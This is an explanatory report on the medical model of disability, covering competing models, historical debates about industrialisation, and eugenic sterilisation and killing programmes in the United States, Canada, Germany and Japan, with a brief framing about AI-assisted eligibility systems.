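# The medical model of disability: its record of harm and its use in AI-assisted eligibility and diagnosis

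## What is the medical model of disability, and where did it come from?

The medical model of disability is the view that disability is an attribute of a person, caused by a disease, injury or other health condition, which a doctor can diagnose and should treat where possible. Much of medical practice in Europe and North America is based on it, as are many of the rules for who gets disability benefits, and people who have never thought about the matter tend to hold some version of it. Since the 1970s, disabled activists and scholars, many of them British, have argued that the model is wrong about what disability is and has seriously harmed disabled people. Some researchers now extend this criticism to artificial intelligence, because software that sorts benefit claims or reads medical records applies whatever definition of disability its designers chose.

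*Definition drives design* (Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues, 2022) argues that medicalisation, the treatment of disability as a matter for medicine, has facilitated "significant and consistent harms to disabled people since the Industrial Revolution", including eugenics policies, medical errors and unnecessary interventions. Its authors are computer scientists and disability scholars, some of them disabled. They also argue that AI built on the medical model mostly analyses diagnoses and pathology and ignores how disabled people live. They attribute this bias to particular design decisions, which they think designers could make differently.

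Both charges depend on what one takes disability to be, and at least four answers are in use.

### Four models of disability

The social model began with a distinction between impairment and disability, which everyday English treats as the same thing. The Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS), a British organisation of disabled people, drew the distinction in 1976, and *Attitudes and Disabled People* (Finkelstein, 1980) quotes its definition. An impairment is a missing or defective limb, organ or mechanism of the body. Disability is the disadvantage that people with impairments suffer because society takes little or no account of them and so excludes them from ordinary activities. On the social model, barriers and bad treatment disable people who have impairments, and UPIAS called this a form of oppression.

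Victor Finkelstein, a psychologist at the Open University and a member of UPIAS, explained the idea with an imaginary community where everyone uses a wheelchair and the residents have built everything to suit themselves, with low doors and ceilings. Able-bodied people who move there hit their heads on the door frames, cannot find work and become poor. They are disabled in this community, although their bodies have not changed.

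British officials at the time used the words differently. Finkelstein quotes a 1971 government survey in which a man who has lost a leg is impaired, and also disabled because he moves about less easily. But he may not be "handicapped" if he has a good artificial leg, a desk job and a car with hand controls. In that scheme, disability is still a fact about the man's body, and only handicap depends on his circumstances. UPIAS dropped the term "handicap" and redefined "disability" as something caused by society.

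Its definition covered only physical impairment. Mike Oliver, the disabled sociologist who named the social model, wanted a wider one. In *The Politics of Disablement* (1990), he counted as disabling the questionable notions of intelligence that hold back people with learning difficulties, the public's ignorance of sign language, the shortage of braille books, and hostility towards people with hidden conditions such as epilepsy. On this wider reading, a difference or loss in how a mind works can also be an impairment.

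The feminist scholar Alison Kafer set out the relational model in 2013. Newman-Griffis and colleagues quote her description of disability as "experienced in and through relationships; it does not occur in isolation". In her model, disability is also a political identity, which people can use to find each other and press for change, and which others can use to mark them off and exclude them. The model leaves more room for the body than the strict social model does, and it includes things that doctors and architects don't usually consider, such as who looks after whom and who has a say in the rules.

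The biopsychosocial model treats disability as the joint result of a health condition, personal factors and surroundings. The World Health Organization based its 2001 International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health on this view. The classification provides a standard vocabulary for recording impairments, limits on what a person can do, restrictions on taking part in social life, and features of the environment that help or hinder. Newman-Griffis and colleagues describe the social model in much the same terms, as an interaction between a person and an environment. Their description is much milder than the UPIAS charge of oppression, so it helps to check which version of the social model a writer means.

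### How the models judge two people

Two cases from Newman-Griffis and colleagues illustrate the difference. One person has a diagnosis of chronic pain, suitable medication and people who help. The other has severe arthritis that makes moving about in daily life very difficult, but has no diagnosis that meets the official definition of disability. The judgements below under the medical and social models come from Newman-Griffis and colleagues, and the other two follow from the definitions.

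| Model | Chronic pain, diagnosed and well supported | Severe arthritis, no qualifying diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Disabled, because a recognised condition is on record | Not disabled for official purposes, however hard daily life is |
| Social | Hardly disabled at present | Disabled wherever stairs, distances or working practices demand mobility |
| Relational | Depends on whether the helping relationships last, and on whether the person identifies with other disabled people | Disabled partly by the refusal of recognition, and a possible ally of others in the same position |
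| Biopsychosocial | Has a health condition, with few limits on activity in these surroundings | Has a health condition, marked limits on activity, and surroundings that make them worse |

A benefits office that uses a pathology-first definition counts someone as disabled only if a listed diagnosis or impairment is on record. Such an office would accept the person with chronic pain and turn away the person with arthritis, whose diagnosis does not satisfy the rule. The rule may not account for the flight of stairs to that person's flat. If the benefit is meant to help people whose condition stops them from managing, the refusal is a wrongful denial, meaning a refusal of support to someone who meets the purpose of the scheme.

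In the chronic-pain case, the person is hardly disabled partly because of medication, which acts on the body and does not remove barriers such as stairs. A strict follower of UPIAS could therefore say that the impairment has eased and that the case is not evidence about barriers. Without the medication or the helpers, the same person might be unable to work, so an assessor who looked only at present difficulties could withdraw the support that keeps those difficulties small.

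### A name that critics gave

Few doctors would say they follow the medical model. The term is used mainly by people who reject the view, and some of them object to the term too. In *The Individual and Social Models of Disability*, Oliver (1990) told a workshop held with the research unit of the Royal College of Physicians that "there is no such thing as the medical model of disability". In 1983 he had contrasted a social model with an individual model, which places the problem inside the person and traces it to bodily limitations or psychological loss. The individual model rests on what Oliver called the personal tragedy theory, the idea that disability is a terrible accident that strikes unlucky individuals at random. Medicalisation was one component of the individual model, since charities and psychologists could also treat disability as an individual problem without involving doctors.

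This report uses "medical model" in its narrower sense, to mean the view that disability is a diagnosable attribute of a person. A broader definition could put blame in the wrong place. If the term covered every practice that treats disability as a private misfortune, evidence against it might actually be evidence against charity or the way a welfare office works.

There are reasonable arguments for the medical model. Diagnoses give doctors in different countries a shared term for the same condition. Without shared categories, researchers could not recruit comparable patients for a drug trial, and a health ministry could not tell how many people have cerebral palsy or whether the number is rising. The model also supports medical treatment, which often helps with seizures, infections and pain, while building a ramp does not.

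Oliver accepted that doctors have a proper role in stabilising a person's condition at the outset and in treating illness, whether or not the illness is related to the disability. He objected to doctors' authority extending beyond illness to where someone lives, which school a child attends, whether an adult works and what benefits that adult receives. He also objected to what he called the ideology of normality, under which surgery and rehabilitation aim to bring a person as near to normal as possible, whatever the pain involved. He attributed these problems to doctors' training rather than to bad character. In his view, doctors are taught that they are the experts, and they fall back on the skills they have when they meet a social problem.

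The social model has its own critics, many of them within disability studies. According to Newman-Griffis and colleagues, these critics think the model emphasises the environment so much that it plays down the biological and medical side of people's lives. Pain is the obvious example. Finkelstein wrote that once society removes the barriers, "the disability itself is eliminated", and he denied that an impairment need be a loss at all. He argued that a blind person has taken another road, and has lost something only if one first makes sight the standard; one could as well describe hearing as the loss of peaceful silence. That is at least arguable for blindness and deafness. It is hard to see how it could apply to chronic pain or a worsening disease, which are bad for the person who has them however accessible their surroundings are. A defender can reply that UPIAS never denied this, because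 it classed pain as impairment and kept "disability" for the rest. That reply is consistent, but it means the model barely addresses pain, which may be the worst part of someone's day.

The social model is also harder to apply in practice. A record system can store a diagnosis as a code, but applying the social model means finding out what a person needs to do, where, and what gets in the way, all of which changes from one place to the next. Newman-Griffis and colleagues report that officials and clinicians who favour the social model in principle often use medical definitions when they have to measure something, partly because their forms and procedures already contain them.

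### Factories, poor relief and the word "normal"

The origin of the medical model is disputed. The best-known account traces it to the rise of factory work. According to this account, most people before industrialisation worked in or near the home, largely at their own pace, and a person with an impairment could do a share of the work. UK Disability History Month's *Broadsheet 2024* (2024) cites a survey of the poor at Cumwhitton, near Carlisle, which recorded a 45-year-old man with a "lameness" who made baskets and beehives to help support himself and his elderly mother. Factories then brought fixed hours, supervision and machines built for a standard worker. People who could not keep up lost their work and ended up in workhouses, asylums and hospitals.

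Finkelstein divided this history into phases. At first disabled people, then called "cripples", lived among the rest of the poor, and many begged. Large-scale industry, with production lines "geared to able-bodied norms", then made them unemployable, and institutions separated them from their communities. The professions that would treat and manage them grew inside these institutions, and the public came to see disabled people as passive victims of misfortune. In 1980, Finkelstein thought a later phase was just beginning, in which electronic technology and the disabled people's movement would undo the separation.

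This history is thin, as Finkelstein acknowledged when he said the monograph was not the place for a historical analysis. Much of it is conjecture about what "must have" happened. His main illustration of the early phase, when impaired people still mixed freely with other beggars, is an 1894 magazine report on a London society that hunted fraudulent beggars. By then Britain had had factories for more than a century and large asylums for decades, so the phases either overlapped a great deal or did not follow one another as he supposed.

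Oliver developed the argument into a fuller theory. He proposed that capitalism needs a particular kind of workforce, and that people came to see disability as an individual problem because some individuals did not fit that need. In his account, they came to see it as a medical problem because the medical profession was gaining power at the same time. He wrote that there was too little material to compare capitalist countries properly, and that readers would have to judge the book on "the coherence of the argument advanced rather than the evidence it marshals".

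The sociologist Colin Barnes has defended the thesis in stronger and weaker forms. In a chapter on employment, Barnes wrote that most disabled people have been denied access to the workplace since the industrial revolution. Barnes (2019), in *Understanding the Social Model of Disability*, is more cautious and accepts that there is substantial evidence of widespread oppression and prejudice before industrialisation. In this version, industrial capitalism made oppression systematic by turning old fears into policies and institutions. Barnes lists medicalisation as one of several causes, alongside urbanisation, changing work patterns, utilitarian thought, eugenics and social Darwinism. If Oliver is right about the order of events, the economy had begun to exclude disabled people before doctors took charge of them.

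In *The Disabled State* (1984), the American political scientist Deborah Stone emphasises the state's role in this history. In a market economy most people live by working, so a government that supports people in need has to decide who may receive support without working. The English Poor Law, the system of local relief for the destitute, did this by sorting applicants into categories. After the reform of 1834, the authorities wanted to deny able-bodied applicants any relief outside the workhouse, so they had to define who was not able-bodied. Stone identifies five such groups: children, the sick, the insane, "defectives", and the aged and infirm. Because applicants had good reason to exaggerate, officials wanted evidence of incapacity that did not depend on the applicant's word, and they used doctors' certificates to distinguish people who were unable to work from those who were unwilling.

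In Stone's account, the pressure to define disability medically came largely from administrators who had to ration money, and it would have existed whatever doctors believed about disabled lives. That pressure continued after the Poor Law ended. In *Disabled People and the Long-term Sick*, a chapter of his study of poverty in Britain, the sociologist Peter Townsend complained that "clinical and administrative criteria" had made disabled people look like a mixed collection of patients with different medical needs. Townsend argued that most of them needed much the same things: education, work, money and housing.

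In *Enforcing Normalcy* (1995), the literary scholar Lennard Davis traces another source of the model, the idea of a normal body. English speakers began to use "normal" in its present sense only around 1840. Earlier writers had measured bodies against an ideal, such as a sculpture of a god, which nobody expected a living person to match. Davis attributes the change to statistics. Astronomers knew that repeated measurements of a star's position cluster around a central value in a bell-shaped curve. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet found the same curve in human measurements, such as the chest sizes of Scottish soldiers. He concluded that the "average man" was the true type and that other men deviated from it somewhat like errors in measurement. Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, later ranked people by their position on the curve.

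Once the average is the standard, some people will inevitably deviate from it, and medicine can try to return them to it. Oliver complained to the physicians about this idea of normality. Davis's evidence, however, is mostly about words and ideas. It can show that this way of thinking had become available by the middle of the nineteenth century, but other kinds of records are needed to show whether employers and doctors acted on it, and how often.

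### Disabled workers in industry

Historians have begun to examine such records, and coal mining has proved the hardest case for the factory thesis. In *Disability in the Industrial Revolution*, Blackie and Turner studied British mining between 1780 and 1880, when coal fuelled the growth of industrial cities and mining maimed many of its workers. They found that disabled mineworkers were under pressure to go back to work wherever possible, and that new medical services grew up to get them there. If industry had simply expelled impaired workers, the pits should have been among the first places to do so, because the labour was so heavy.

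*Disability and Work in the Coal Economy* (2024), a chapter by the same historians that UK Disability History Month has put online, quotes Thomas Burt, who moved coal underground with ponies as a teenager in the 1850s. Burt wrote that he had never seen "so many crutches, so many empty jacket sleeves, so many wooden legs" as at Murton Colliery in County Durham. One man's recollection, published in 1924, cannot establish how many of those people were still earning, but it fits the wider finding and is hard to reconcile with the idea that industrial communities had sent their impaired members away.

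Coal may be a special case. Miners mostly acquired their impairments at work, as grown men with skills and workmates, and collieries short of labour had lighter jobs to offer them. A child born with cerebral palsy in the same village had none of those advantages. Expecting injured men to return to the pit is also not the same as welcoming them. So a defender of Finkelstein and Oliver could concede that mining was an exception and limit the argument to factories, where machines and the clock governed the work.

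The evidence there is also mixed. History Workshop's *Unwritten Histories of Disabled Workers* places disabled people in textile production, Britain's leading industry of the period, and notes that some of them testified to the parliamentary committee on factory conditions in 1832 and the government inquiry of 1833. Campaigners for factory reform had reason to put forward the most visibly damaged workers, so the testimony is a poor guide to numbers, but it does show that disabled people worked in the mills. Ford's later hiring also fits awkwardly with Finkelstein's account, which centres on the production line. The historian Sarah Rose records in *Work* that the Ford Motor Company hired tens of thousands of elderly and disabled workers, at full wages, between the 1910s and the 1940s.

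Rose does not conclude that disabled workers fared well. Americans increasingly assumed they were idle, and in 1922 the social worker George Mangold told a conference on industrial accidents that no "crippled" man had a right to be idle, although most of the people he was talking about were not. Disabled workers were excluded from different trades at different times, and people could come to believe that they did not work before this was true. This counts against the strong form of the industrialisation thesis, but less against Barnes's cautious one. It barely affects Stone's account, because a state can demand certificates from people who cannot find work however many there are.

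Medicine's role also looks more varied than the thesis suggests. Doctors in the coalfields treated injured men so that they could return to paid work, while under the Poor Law a doctor's signature could excuse someone from working. Both practices treat disability as a condition of the individual body.

### The claim about harm and its source

Newman-Griffis and colleagues cite one source for their sentence about harm since the Industrial Revolution, a philosophical article on medical error called *The Harm of Ableism* (Peña-Guzmán and Reynolds, 2019). Peña-Guzmán and Reynolds argue that disabled patients run a higher risk of medical error than other patients, and that ableism is a large part of the reason. Ableism is prejudice, or a set of assumptions, that ranks people by ability and treats disabled lives as worse. They treat it as an "epistemic schema", a largely unnoticed framework that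 affects which facts a clinician takes in and whom the clinician believes. They describe four ways it can distort a consultation, including testimonial injustice.

They argue that ableism spoils communication between doctor and patient, and that this leads to medical error. They cite a good deal of research connecting poor communication to error, including interview studies and analyses of malpractice lawsuits. But they say that empirical research connecting ableism to poor communication is scarce, and that much of their analysis will be speculative. They describe themselves as "hypothesizing, rather than proving" a causal connection, and they ask other researchers to confirm or refute it. Elsewhere in the article they say that they "demonstrate" that ableism leads to medical error, which is too strong given that caveat.

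The article is weak evidence for a claim about two centuries. It is mainly about medical error, one of the three harms that Newman-Griffis and colleagues list, and it offers only a hypothesis about that harm. It also concerns ableism, which is different from the medical model. A doctor may believe that disability is a diagnosable condition without thinking less of the patient's life. According to Barnes's own evidence, many people despised disabled people long before there were factories or medical certificates, so contempt does not require a theory of diagnosis.

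None of this makes the claim false, because eugenic laws, clinical mistakes and unwanted operations are documented independently of the weak 2022 citation. But Newman-Griffis and colleagues wrote that medicalisation "facilitated" the harms, which is a weaker claim than saying it caused them. A diagnosis can facilitate harm if officials use it to pick people out, even when the wish to harm them, or to save money, came from somewhere else.

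## What part did diagnosis play in eugenics?

The role of diagnosis is easier to trace in eugenics than in the other harms that Newman-Griffis and colleagues attribute to medicalisation. Legislators in North America, Germany and Japan wrote diagnoses into their sterilisation laws, and the officials who applied those laws kept files. Historians can often tell from these files who filled in the form, who made the decision and what reasons they gave.

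Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, from the Greek for "well born". Caulfield and Robertson, in *Eugenic Policies in Alberta* (1996), explain that the movement made some proposals to encourage people with admired traits to have children, but mainly tried to stop other people from having them, through sterilisation, marriage bans and confinement in institutions. Many eugenists believed that intellectual disability and mental illness were almost entirely hereditary, and they believed the same of pauperism, crime and prostitution, which no doctor could detect by physical examination. A government that wanted to act on these beliefs needed a way to identify people with supposedly bad heredity, and psychologists in the United States offered one.

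### A test for schoolchildren becomes a legal category

The French psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon published their intelligence scale in 1905 to find Paris schoolchildren who needed special teaching. A child worked through increasingly difficult tasks, and the examiner expressed the result as a mental age. Binet regarded the score as a rough guide to how a child was doing at the time and warned teachers against treating it as fixed.

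Henry Goddard, who directed research at an institution for "feeble-minded" children in Vineland, New Jersey, brought the scale to America in 1908 and treated the score as exactly that. In 1910 he persuaded the professional association of American institution staff to classify residents by mental age. Those below three were "idiots" and those from three to seven were "imbeciles". He invented the word "moron" for adults with a mental age of eight to twelve. Doctors had been able to recognise most people in the lower groups without a test. The people he called morons looked and talked like their neighbours, and many earned a living, so only a score or somebody's opinion of their conduct could identify them. Goddard thought this made them the most dangerous group, and he believed they inherited their condition through a single gene.

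Goddard's category of "moron" soon came into doubt. When psychologists tested American army recruits during the First World War, about 47 per cent of the white recruits had a mental age below thirteen, which placed them within or below the moron range. A test that classes nearly half of a country's young men as mentally defective is measuring something else, probably schooling and familiarity with tests. In 1928 Goddard changed his position, writing that morons were not incurable and did not generally need to live in institutions.

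Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907. Caulfield and Robertson count fifteen states with such laws by 1917 and thirty-one by 1937. *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* (Tabery, Novak and colleagues, 2023) reports that programmes in thirty-two states sterilised over 60,000 people, and that Utah's lasted well into the 1970s.

### Carrie Buck

Virginia's 1924 law made a diagnosis grounds for sterilization. The Supreme Court's opinion, reprinted in Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell* (1927), describes the procedure. The superintendent of a state institution petitioned its board of directors, swearing to the facts and to the opinion that an inmate had a hereditary form of insanity or "imbecility". The inmate and a guardian received notice and could attend a hearing. The board ruled, and either side could appeal to the county court and then to the state's highest court.

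Carrie Buck was eighteen at the time of her trial and lived in the State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble Minded, as did her mother. Her foster family had sent her there after she became pregnant, and she later said that a relative of theirs had raped her. Colony staff had given her a mental age of nine, which classed her as a "moron" on Goddard's scale. Harry Laughlin, the leading American campaigner for sterilisation, gave written expert evidence on her heredity without having met her. A social worker told the court that Buck's baby, then about seven months old, did not look quite normal. Buck's lawyer, a former director of the Colony, called no witnesses. The baby, Vivian, later made her school's honour roll and died of an illness at eight.

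The Supreme Court upheld the order eight to one. Justice Pierce Butler dissented without giving reasons. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes praised the procedure and found "no doubt" that Buck had received due process. He took it as settled that she, her mother and her daughter were feeble-minded, and wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". The hearings and appeals therefore protected Buck from procedural errors by the superintendent but did little to protect her from a wrong diagnosis, because each court relied on the findings of the one below.

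Holmes's opinion contains very little medicine. He wrote of preventing crime and of people who "sap the strength of the State". He also repeated the legislature's financial argument that Virginia was supporting many "defective persons" who could safely leave and support themselves once they were unable to have children. On that reasoning, sterilisation was a condition of discharge, and every discharge freed a bed. According to the encyclopedia.com entry *Buck v. Bell*, later Supreme Court decisions have "all but expressly abrogated" the ruling. The court has never formally overturned it.

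### Who the California hospitals chose

California passed the country's third sterilisation law in 1909 and carried out about 20,000 operations, a third of the national total. The law let the medical superintendents of state homes and hospitals sterilise patients they classed as feeble-minded or as having a condition likely to pass to their descendants. The superintendent filled in a form recommending the operation, and thousands of these forms survive. *Disproportionate Sterilization of Latinos Under California’s Eugenic Sterilization Program, 1920–1945* (Novak, Lira and colleagues, 2018) used 17,362 of them to test whether ethnicity affected who was recommended.

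The forms did not record ethnicity consistently, so the researchers identified Latino patients by their Spanish surnames. They took the number of people at risk from census records of the institutions' residents in 1920, 1930 and 1940, and estimated it for the years between. After adjusting for age, year and differences between institutions, they found that the rate of recommendation was 23 per cent higher for Latino men than for other men, and 59 per cent higher for Latina women than for other women. Surnames are an imperfect guide to ethnicity, and a recommendation does not prove that an operation followed. Neither problem seems likely to have produced a gap as large as the one among women.

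Everyone in the comparison already lived in a state institution, so different rates of institutionalization do not explain the gap. But the model did not adjust for diagnosis. Doctors may have diagnosed Latina patients as feeble-minded more often and then treated everyone with that label alike. *Mexican Americans and Eugenic Sterilization* (Lira and Stern, 2014) describes a similar pattern, in which staff justified sterilizing patients of Mexican origin by portraying them as mentally defective and too fertile. If doctors did this, prejudice shaped the diagnosis itself, and a later check that each patient had a qualifying diagnosis would have missed it.

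The Center for Genetics and Society's *Mexican Americans Sterilized Disproportionately in California Institutions, Study Says* describes a case from 1936, in which doctors at California's Pacific Colony diagnosed a sixteen-year-old girl as a sexually deviant "high moron" and ordered her sterilisation. Her parents objected on religious grounds, but the doctors dismissed their pleas. The diagnosis combined a range of test scores with a judgement about her sexual behaviour.

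*Racialization and Reproduction*, a study of Asian immigrants based on the same kind of form, found that California's institutions sterilised Asian-born women at twice the rate of US-born women, while the rates for men did not differ significantly. This pattern is hard to explain by hereditary disease.

### Leilani Muir's score

Alberta's 1928 sterilisation law set up a four-member Eugenics Board, which could authorise the sterilisation of patients about to leave a mental hospital if it thought they might pass on a disability. At first, the board needed consent from the patient or a relative. In 1937 the province dropped that requirement for people classed as "mental defectives" but kept it for those classed as "psychotic", so a patient's right to refuse then depended on which of the two diagnoses the board accepted. Before the law was repealed in 1972, the board recommended 4,739 people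 for sterilisation and surgeons operated on 2,834 of them, though other counts differ by a dozen or so.

Leilani Muir entered the Provincial Training School, an institution for children classed as mentally defective, in 1955, when she was ten. Staff admitted her without testing her intelligence. Her admission form included the words "seems intelligent", according to Edmonton City as Museum Project's *Leilani Muir and Eugenics in Alberta* (2023), and one physician suspected emotional abuse rather than mental deficiency. She did well in the institution's school. In 1957 she scored 64 on an intelligence test, and the board declared her a "mental defective moron" and ordered her sterilisation. In 1959 surgeons cut her fallopian tubes and removed her appendix, but staff told her only about the appendix.

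Muir left the institution in 1965 and married. When she could not conceive, she discovered that the surgeons had sterilised her. When psychologists tested her again as an adult, she scored in the normal range. She sued the province, and in 1996 Justice Joanne Veit ruled that it had wrongly sterilised her, called the damage "catastrophic" and awarded about 750,000 Canadian dollars. Lexpert, a Canadian legal magazine, reported that more than 950 other claims had followed by 1999.

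Intelligence scores normally vary by a few points from one sitting to the next, which is far too little to explain the change. She may have done badly on the day because she was unhappy and her family had recently abandoned her. People who knew her had already recorded evidence against the result, but the procedure did not require the board to weigh it or repeat the test. If the score had led only to extra lessons, her teachers could have noticed the mistake and stopped them, but after the operation a better score could help her only in court.

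Historians disagree about how much intelligence test scores mattered to Alberta's eugenics board. Several have written that the board relied heavily on them, with a score of 70 as the cut-off. In *Mere Guesswork* (2023), Reichardt, Stam and Tan-MacNeill argue from the board's records that behaviour, social position and physical appearance were the core evidence, and that test scores mattered mostly in borderline cases. They point out that experts of the time defined "mental defect" to include personality and morals as well as low intelligence. John MacEachran, who chaired the board for thirty-six years, was a philosopher with no training in testing.

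The psychologist Douglas Wahlsten has written that a later chairman testified to an IQ cut-off of 70, which would count against the account given by Reichardt and colleagues. They answer that Wahlsten does not quote the testimony directly, and that other evidence accepted at Muir's trial described a fuller social and medical assessment as normal practice. If they are right, a more accurate test would have saved fewer people than Muir's story suggests, because the board could find mental defect in a girl's manners or her family's poverty without a low score.

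The results fit that interpretation. Caulfield and Robertson report that the law fell disproportionately on women, the unemployed, ethnic minorities and the poor.

### German courts and registration forms

Germany's sterilisation law of July 1933 was more medical in form than any of these. The text in the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Nuremberg Laws* (1933) lists eight conditions: congenital feeble-mindedness, schizophrenia, manic depression, congenital epilepsy, Huntington's disease, hereditary blindness, hereditary deafness and serious inherited malformations. It lists severe alcoholism separately, and the drafters did not claim that it was hereditary.

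Under Germany's 1933 *Law for the Prevention of Offspring with Hereditary Diseases*, doctors had to report patients who seemed to fall under it. A public health doctor or the head of an institution could then apply for a patient's sterilisation to a hereditary health court, where a judge and two doctors sat in private. The patient could appeal to a higher court with the same makeup. If the patient lost and still refused sterilisation, the state physician called the police, and the law allowed "direct force" (translation from German History in Documents and Images). German doctors had sterilised about 400,000 people by 1945.

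Feeble-mindedness, the vaguest of the eight diagnoses, accounted for more than half of the early cases. Examiners used a questionnaire on moral views and school knowledge, such as the capital of France. If a farm labourer failed it but worked hard, a court could treat the work as evidence of a sound mind. It could also find "moral" feeble-mindedness in a woman who answered well but had several children outside marriage. Two doctors on the bench did little to stop this, because the diagnosis allowed such judgements.

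The killing of patients began in 1939 and followed a different procedure. As the Holocaust Memorial Day Trust's *14 July 1933* records, medical professionals murdered many disabled people. The programme for adults in institutions, later known as T4 after its office at Tiergartenstrasse 4 in Berlin, had no public law behind it and no hearings.

The Interior Ministry sent registration forms to hospitals and asylums without explaining their purpose. Staff had to report patients who had certain diagnoses, including schizophrenia, epilepsy and feeble-mindedness, and could do only simple mechanical work or none. They also had to report anyone who had been in an institution for five years, anyone confined as criminally insane, and anyone without German citizenship or "German or related blood". The form had spaces for the diagnosis, the kind of work the patient did, and whether relatives visited.

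Three psychiatrists then each received a copy of the form and marked it with a red plus sign for death or a blue minus sign for life. A senior psychiatrist made the final decision. None of them had to see the patient. One assessor, the asylum director Hermann Pfannmüller, assessed about two thousand forms in less than three weeks. Buses took the selected patients to six killing centres, where staff had murdered about 70,000 people with gas by August 1941. Hitler then halted the gassings, but doctors and nurses went on killing patients with drugs and starvation until the end of the war.

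Ability to work seems to have counted for more than diagnosis in these decisions. German historians who sampled the surviving patient files found that capacity for productive work was the most important factor separating those who died from those who lived. Some asylum directors guessed that the ministry wanted to take useful patients away as labourers, so they understated how well their patients worked in order to keep them, which put those patients at greater risk of being killed. From 1940 the programme's staff collected Jewish patients separately and killed them whatever their diagnosis or abilities.

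### Japan's law and its survivors

Japan passed its Eugenic Protection Act in 1948 and kept it until 1996. According to the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2024), a doctor who found that a patient had a disease or disability listed in the Act, and thought sterilisation necessary in the public interest, could apply to a prefectural board for approval. An amendment soon required doctors to apply in such cases. If the board approved and no appeal succeeded, a designated doctor operated. The 1952 amendments also let doctors apply, with a guardian's agreement, to sterilise people whose mental illness or intellectual disability was not hereditary, even though heredity was the supposed scientific reason for the operation.

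The Act also let a doctor operate without going to a board if the patient consented and the patient, their spouse or a relative had a listed condition.

Officials then pushed for more operations. In 1953 a vice-minister told governors that operations approved by a board could go ahead against a person's will, and that restraint, anaesthetics or deception might be allowed where unavoidable. In 1954 the ministry complained that operations were well below the planned number and asked prefectures to catch up. It wrote again in 1957 because the year's total had fallen short of the number in the budget. A quota for hereditary disease makes no medical sense, because planners can't decide in advance how many people doctors will find to have it.

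The plaintiffs in the 2024 case included a man deaf from birth whose wife had lost her hearing to illness at age three. When she became pregnant in 1960, her mother took her to a hospital, where doctors ended the pregnancy and sterilised her. They treated the mother's agreement as the couple's own. Another plaintiff, born in 1955 with cerebral palsy, was sterilised in March 1968 under the provision for non-hereditary mental illness and intellectual disability. Cerebral palsy affects movement and is not in itself a mental illness or an intellectual disability.

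The Supreme Court of Japan estimated that at least 25,000 people were sterilised under the Act. According to government figures reported in CathNews' *Japan's top court rules eugenics law unconstitutional* (2024), about 16,500 of the operations were forced and 8,500 were done with consent. The court rejected that distinction. It reasoned that people would hardly volunteer for an operation meant to rid the nation of descendants like them, that the Act did nothing to ensure free consent, and that asking for their consent was itself an affront to their dignity. According to a leaflet from こども家庭庁, Japan's Children and Families Agency, the law also led doctors to end the pregnancies of about 59,000 people who had wanted to have a child.

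The judges held that the law had been unconstitutional from the start, and that the state could not escape liability because the time limit for claims had passed. Parliament responded the same year with a new compensation law. It pays 15 million yen to each person who was sterilised and 5 million yen to their spouse, and families can claim for those who have died. Survivors can receive a separate lump sum of 3.2 million yen, and the payment for a forced abortion is 2 million yen.

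Take-up has been low. By the end of September 2026, there had been 2,847 claims of all kinds and 2,061 approvals, according to agency figures reported by 春夏冬 (2026) in *旧優生保護法の補償審査、第20回部会で49件中23件を認定 本人の補償金は8件 9月末の累計認定は2061件*. People who had themselves been sterilised made only 1,164 claims for the main payment, fewer than one for every twenty operations, and officials had approved 933 of them. Many of the other people sterilised must have died. Hospitals and prefectures have often lost the records, so a review panel accepts testimony that is plausible and not clearly unreasonable. Even so, the panel refused 88 of the 249 cases before it at its five meetings from June to October 2026, and deferred 35. The deadline for claims is January 2030.

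### Where it is still lawful

Many countries still allow someone else to consent to the sterilisation of a disabled person. In 2022 the National Women's Law Center, an American legal organisation, counted thirty-one US states, plus Washington, D.C., with laws that permitted it. That same year the European Disability Forum, a federation of disabled people's organisations, found that at least a dozen EU member states allowed it in some form. Spain had ended the practice in 2020. In England and Wales the Court of Protection can authorise the operation for an adult who lacks the capacity to decide, if the judge finds it is in the person's best interests. Australian courts and tribunals have similar powers. Canada is stricter. Its Supreme Court ruled in *Re Eve* (1986) that judges could not authorise sterilisation for non-medical reasons on behalf of a woman unable to consent.

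People applying to have a disabled person sterilised now seldom mention heredity. Parents and carers usually say that they want to prevent a pregnancy the person could not cope with, stop distressing periods, or guard against the consequences of sexual abuse, although sterilisation does not prevent the abuse. Under these laws, the outcome depends mostly on whether the person can understand and make the decision, which a diagnosis alone should not settle. The United Nations disability convention goes further and provides that disabled people, including children, should keep their fertility on an equal basis with others.

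A state can repeat eugenic sterilisation without relying on a diagnosis. *Controlling Reproduction and Disrupting Family Formation* cites an investigation which found that at least 144 women in California prisons were sterilised without proper consent between 2005 and 2012. James Heinrich, a prison gynaecologist, told a reporter that the operations cost little compared with what the state would save in welfare for "unwanted children". Holmes had made much the same argument about public money, but Virginia had first needed to call Carrie Buck feeble-minded.

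### How much did diagnosis explain?

The role of diagnosis varied by condition. A German court could order sterilisation for hereditary deafness even if the person was neither poor nor badly behaved, and the deaf couples in the Japanese case came to doctors' attention because they were deaf. These people were selected because of their diagnosis, even if doctors were careless about whether the deafness was hereditary. But an examiner could diagnose feeble-mindedness from a test score, an illegitimate child, a poor family or a Mexican surname, and it seems to have been the main diagnosis wherever these programmes were large. In those cases, much of the apparent effect of diagnosis was really the effect of class, race or sex.

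The people who passed the laws seldom had medical motives. George Hoadley, the minister who introduced Alberta's bill, was a farmer who told a visitor three years later that breeding livestock had first interested him in heredity. Reichardt and colleagues also mention underfunded mental hospitals, the example of American laws and the lack of organised opposition. Saving money was a common argument, but Caulfield and Robertson think most eugenists cared more about crime. They quote two American campaigners who put the cost of institutions across the "civilized world" at about five billion dollars and called it "trivial" compared with the crime and misery they blamed on "defectives".

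A defender of the medical model can add that eugenics was not medicine, because doctors are supposed to treat patients for their own good, and sterilisation cured nobody of deafness or epilepsy. Eugenics requires the further belief that disabled people are inferior and that the state may prevent their birth, a belief the Japanese court condemned. But officials who think of a social problem as a defect inside certain bodies can much more easily believe that fewer such bodies would solve it. Diagnosis also gave legislators a list of conditions that a doctor could certify and a court could accept. A statute that openly targeted people the state would rather not support would have been hard to write.

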